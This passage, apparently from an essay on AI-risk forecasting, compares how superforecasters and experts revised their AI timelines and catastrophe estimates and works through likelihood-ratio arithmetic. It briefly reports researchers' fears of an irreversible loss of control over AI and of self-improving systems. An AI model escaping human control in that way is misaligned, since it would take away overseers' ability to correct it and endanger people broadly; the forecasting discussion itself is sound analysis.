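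The Harvard result also looks larger than it is. The groups started at similar levels, so the newcomers moved from roughly 50% to 62%, as they would after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The same evidence would move a skeptic from 0.10% to 0.16%. The median skeptic in the 2023 study moved to 0.12%. An argument that visibly shifts an undecided audience would barely change the skeptics' forecasts in percentage points, even if they found it equally convincing.

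### What events have changed since 2022

Superforecasters have become much less conservative about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that LEAP panelists gave in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

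| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months because both groups moved up and the superforecasters moved further. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In the XPT, which used a different definition of advanced AI, the superforecasters' date had been 14 years later than the experts'.

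LEAP is a survey, not a debate, so its panelists were probably responding mostly to events. The superforecasters had more to correct. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies were already at $100 billion in July.

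Experts did better but still made some poor forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Problems was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI solved one in 2026.

Forecasters can expect more from AI without expecting a catastrophe. About 70% of LEAP's superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. But superforecasters do now expect serious accidents. In the next survey, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. So the two groups now largely agree about how soon AI will become very capable and whether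 it will do serious harm. The best way to find out whether they also agree about extinction would be to ask the XPT's participants again.

Events have also made some people on the worried side less worried and others more so. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023, three were reacting to events, and only two gave reasons that had more to do with argument. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that by September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

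Worry seems to be common among AI researchers too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of them favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But that is an opinion about policy, which people can hold whether their forecast is 1% or 50%.

News that worries both groups may not bring their forecasts closer. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of catastrophe would raise the skeptics' forecast from 0.12% to 0.36% and the concerned group's from 20% to 43%, more than doubling the gap in percentage points.
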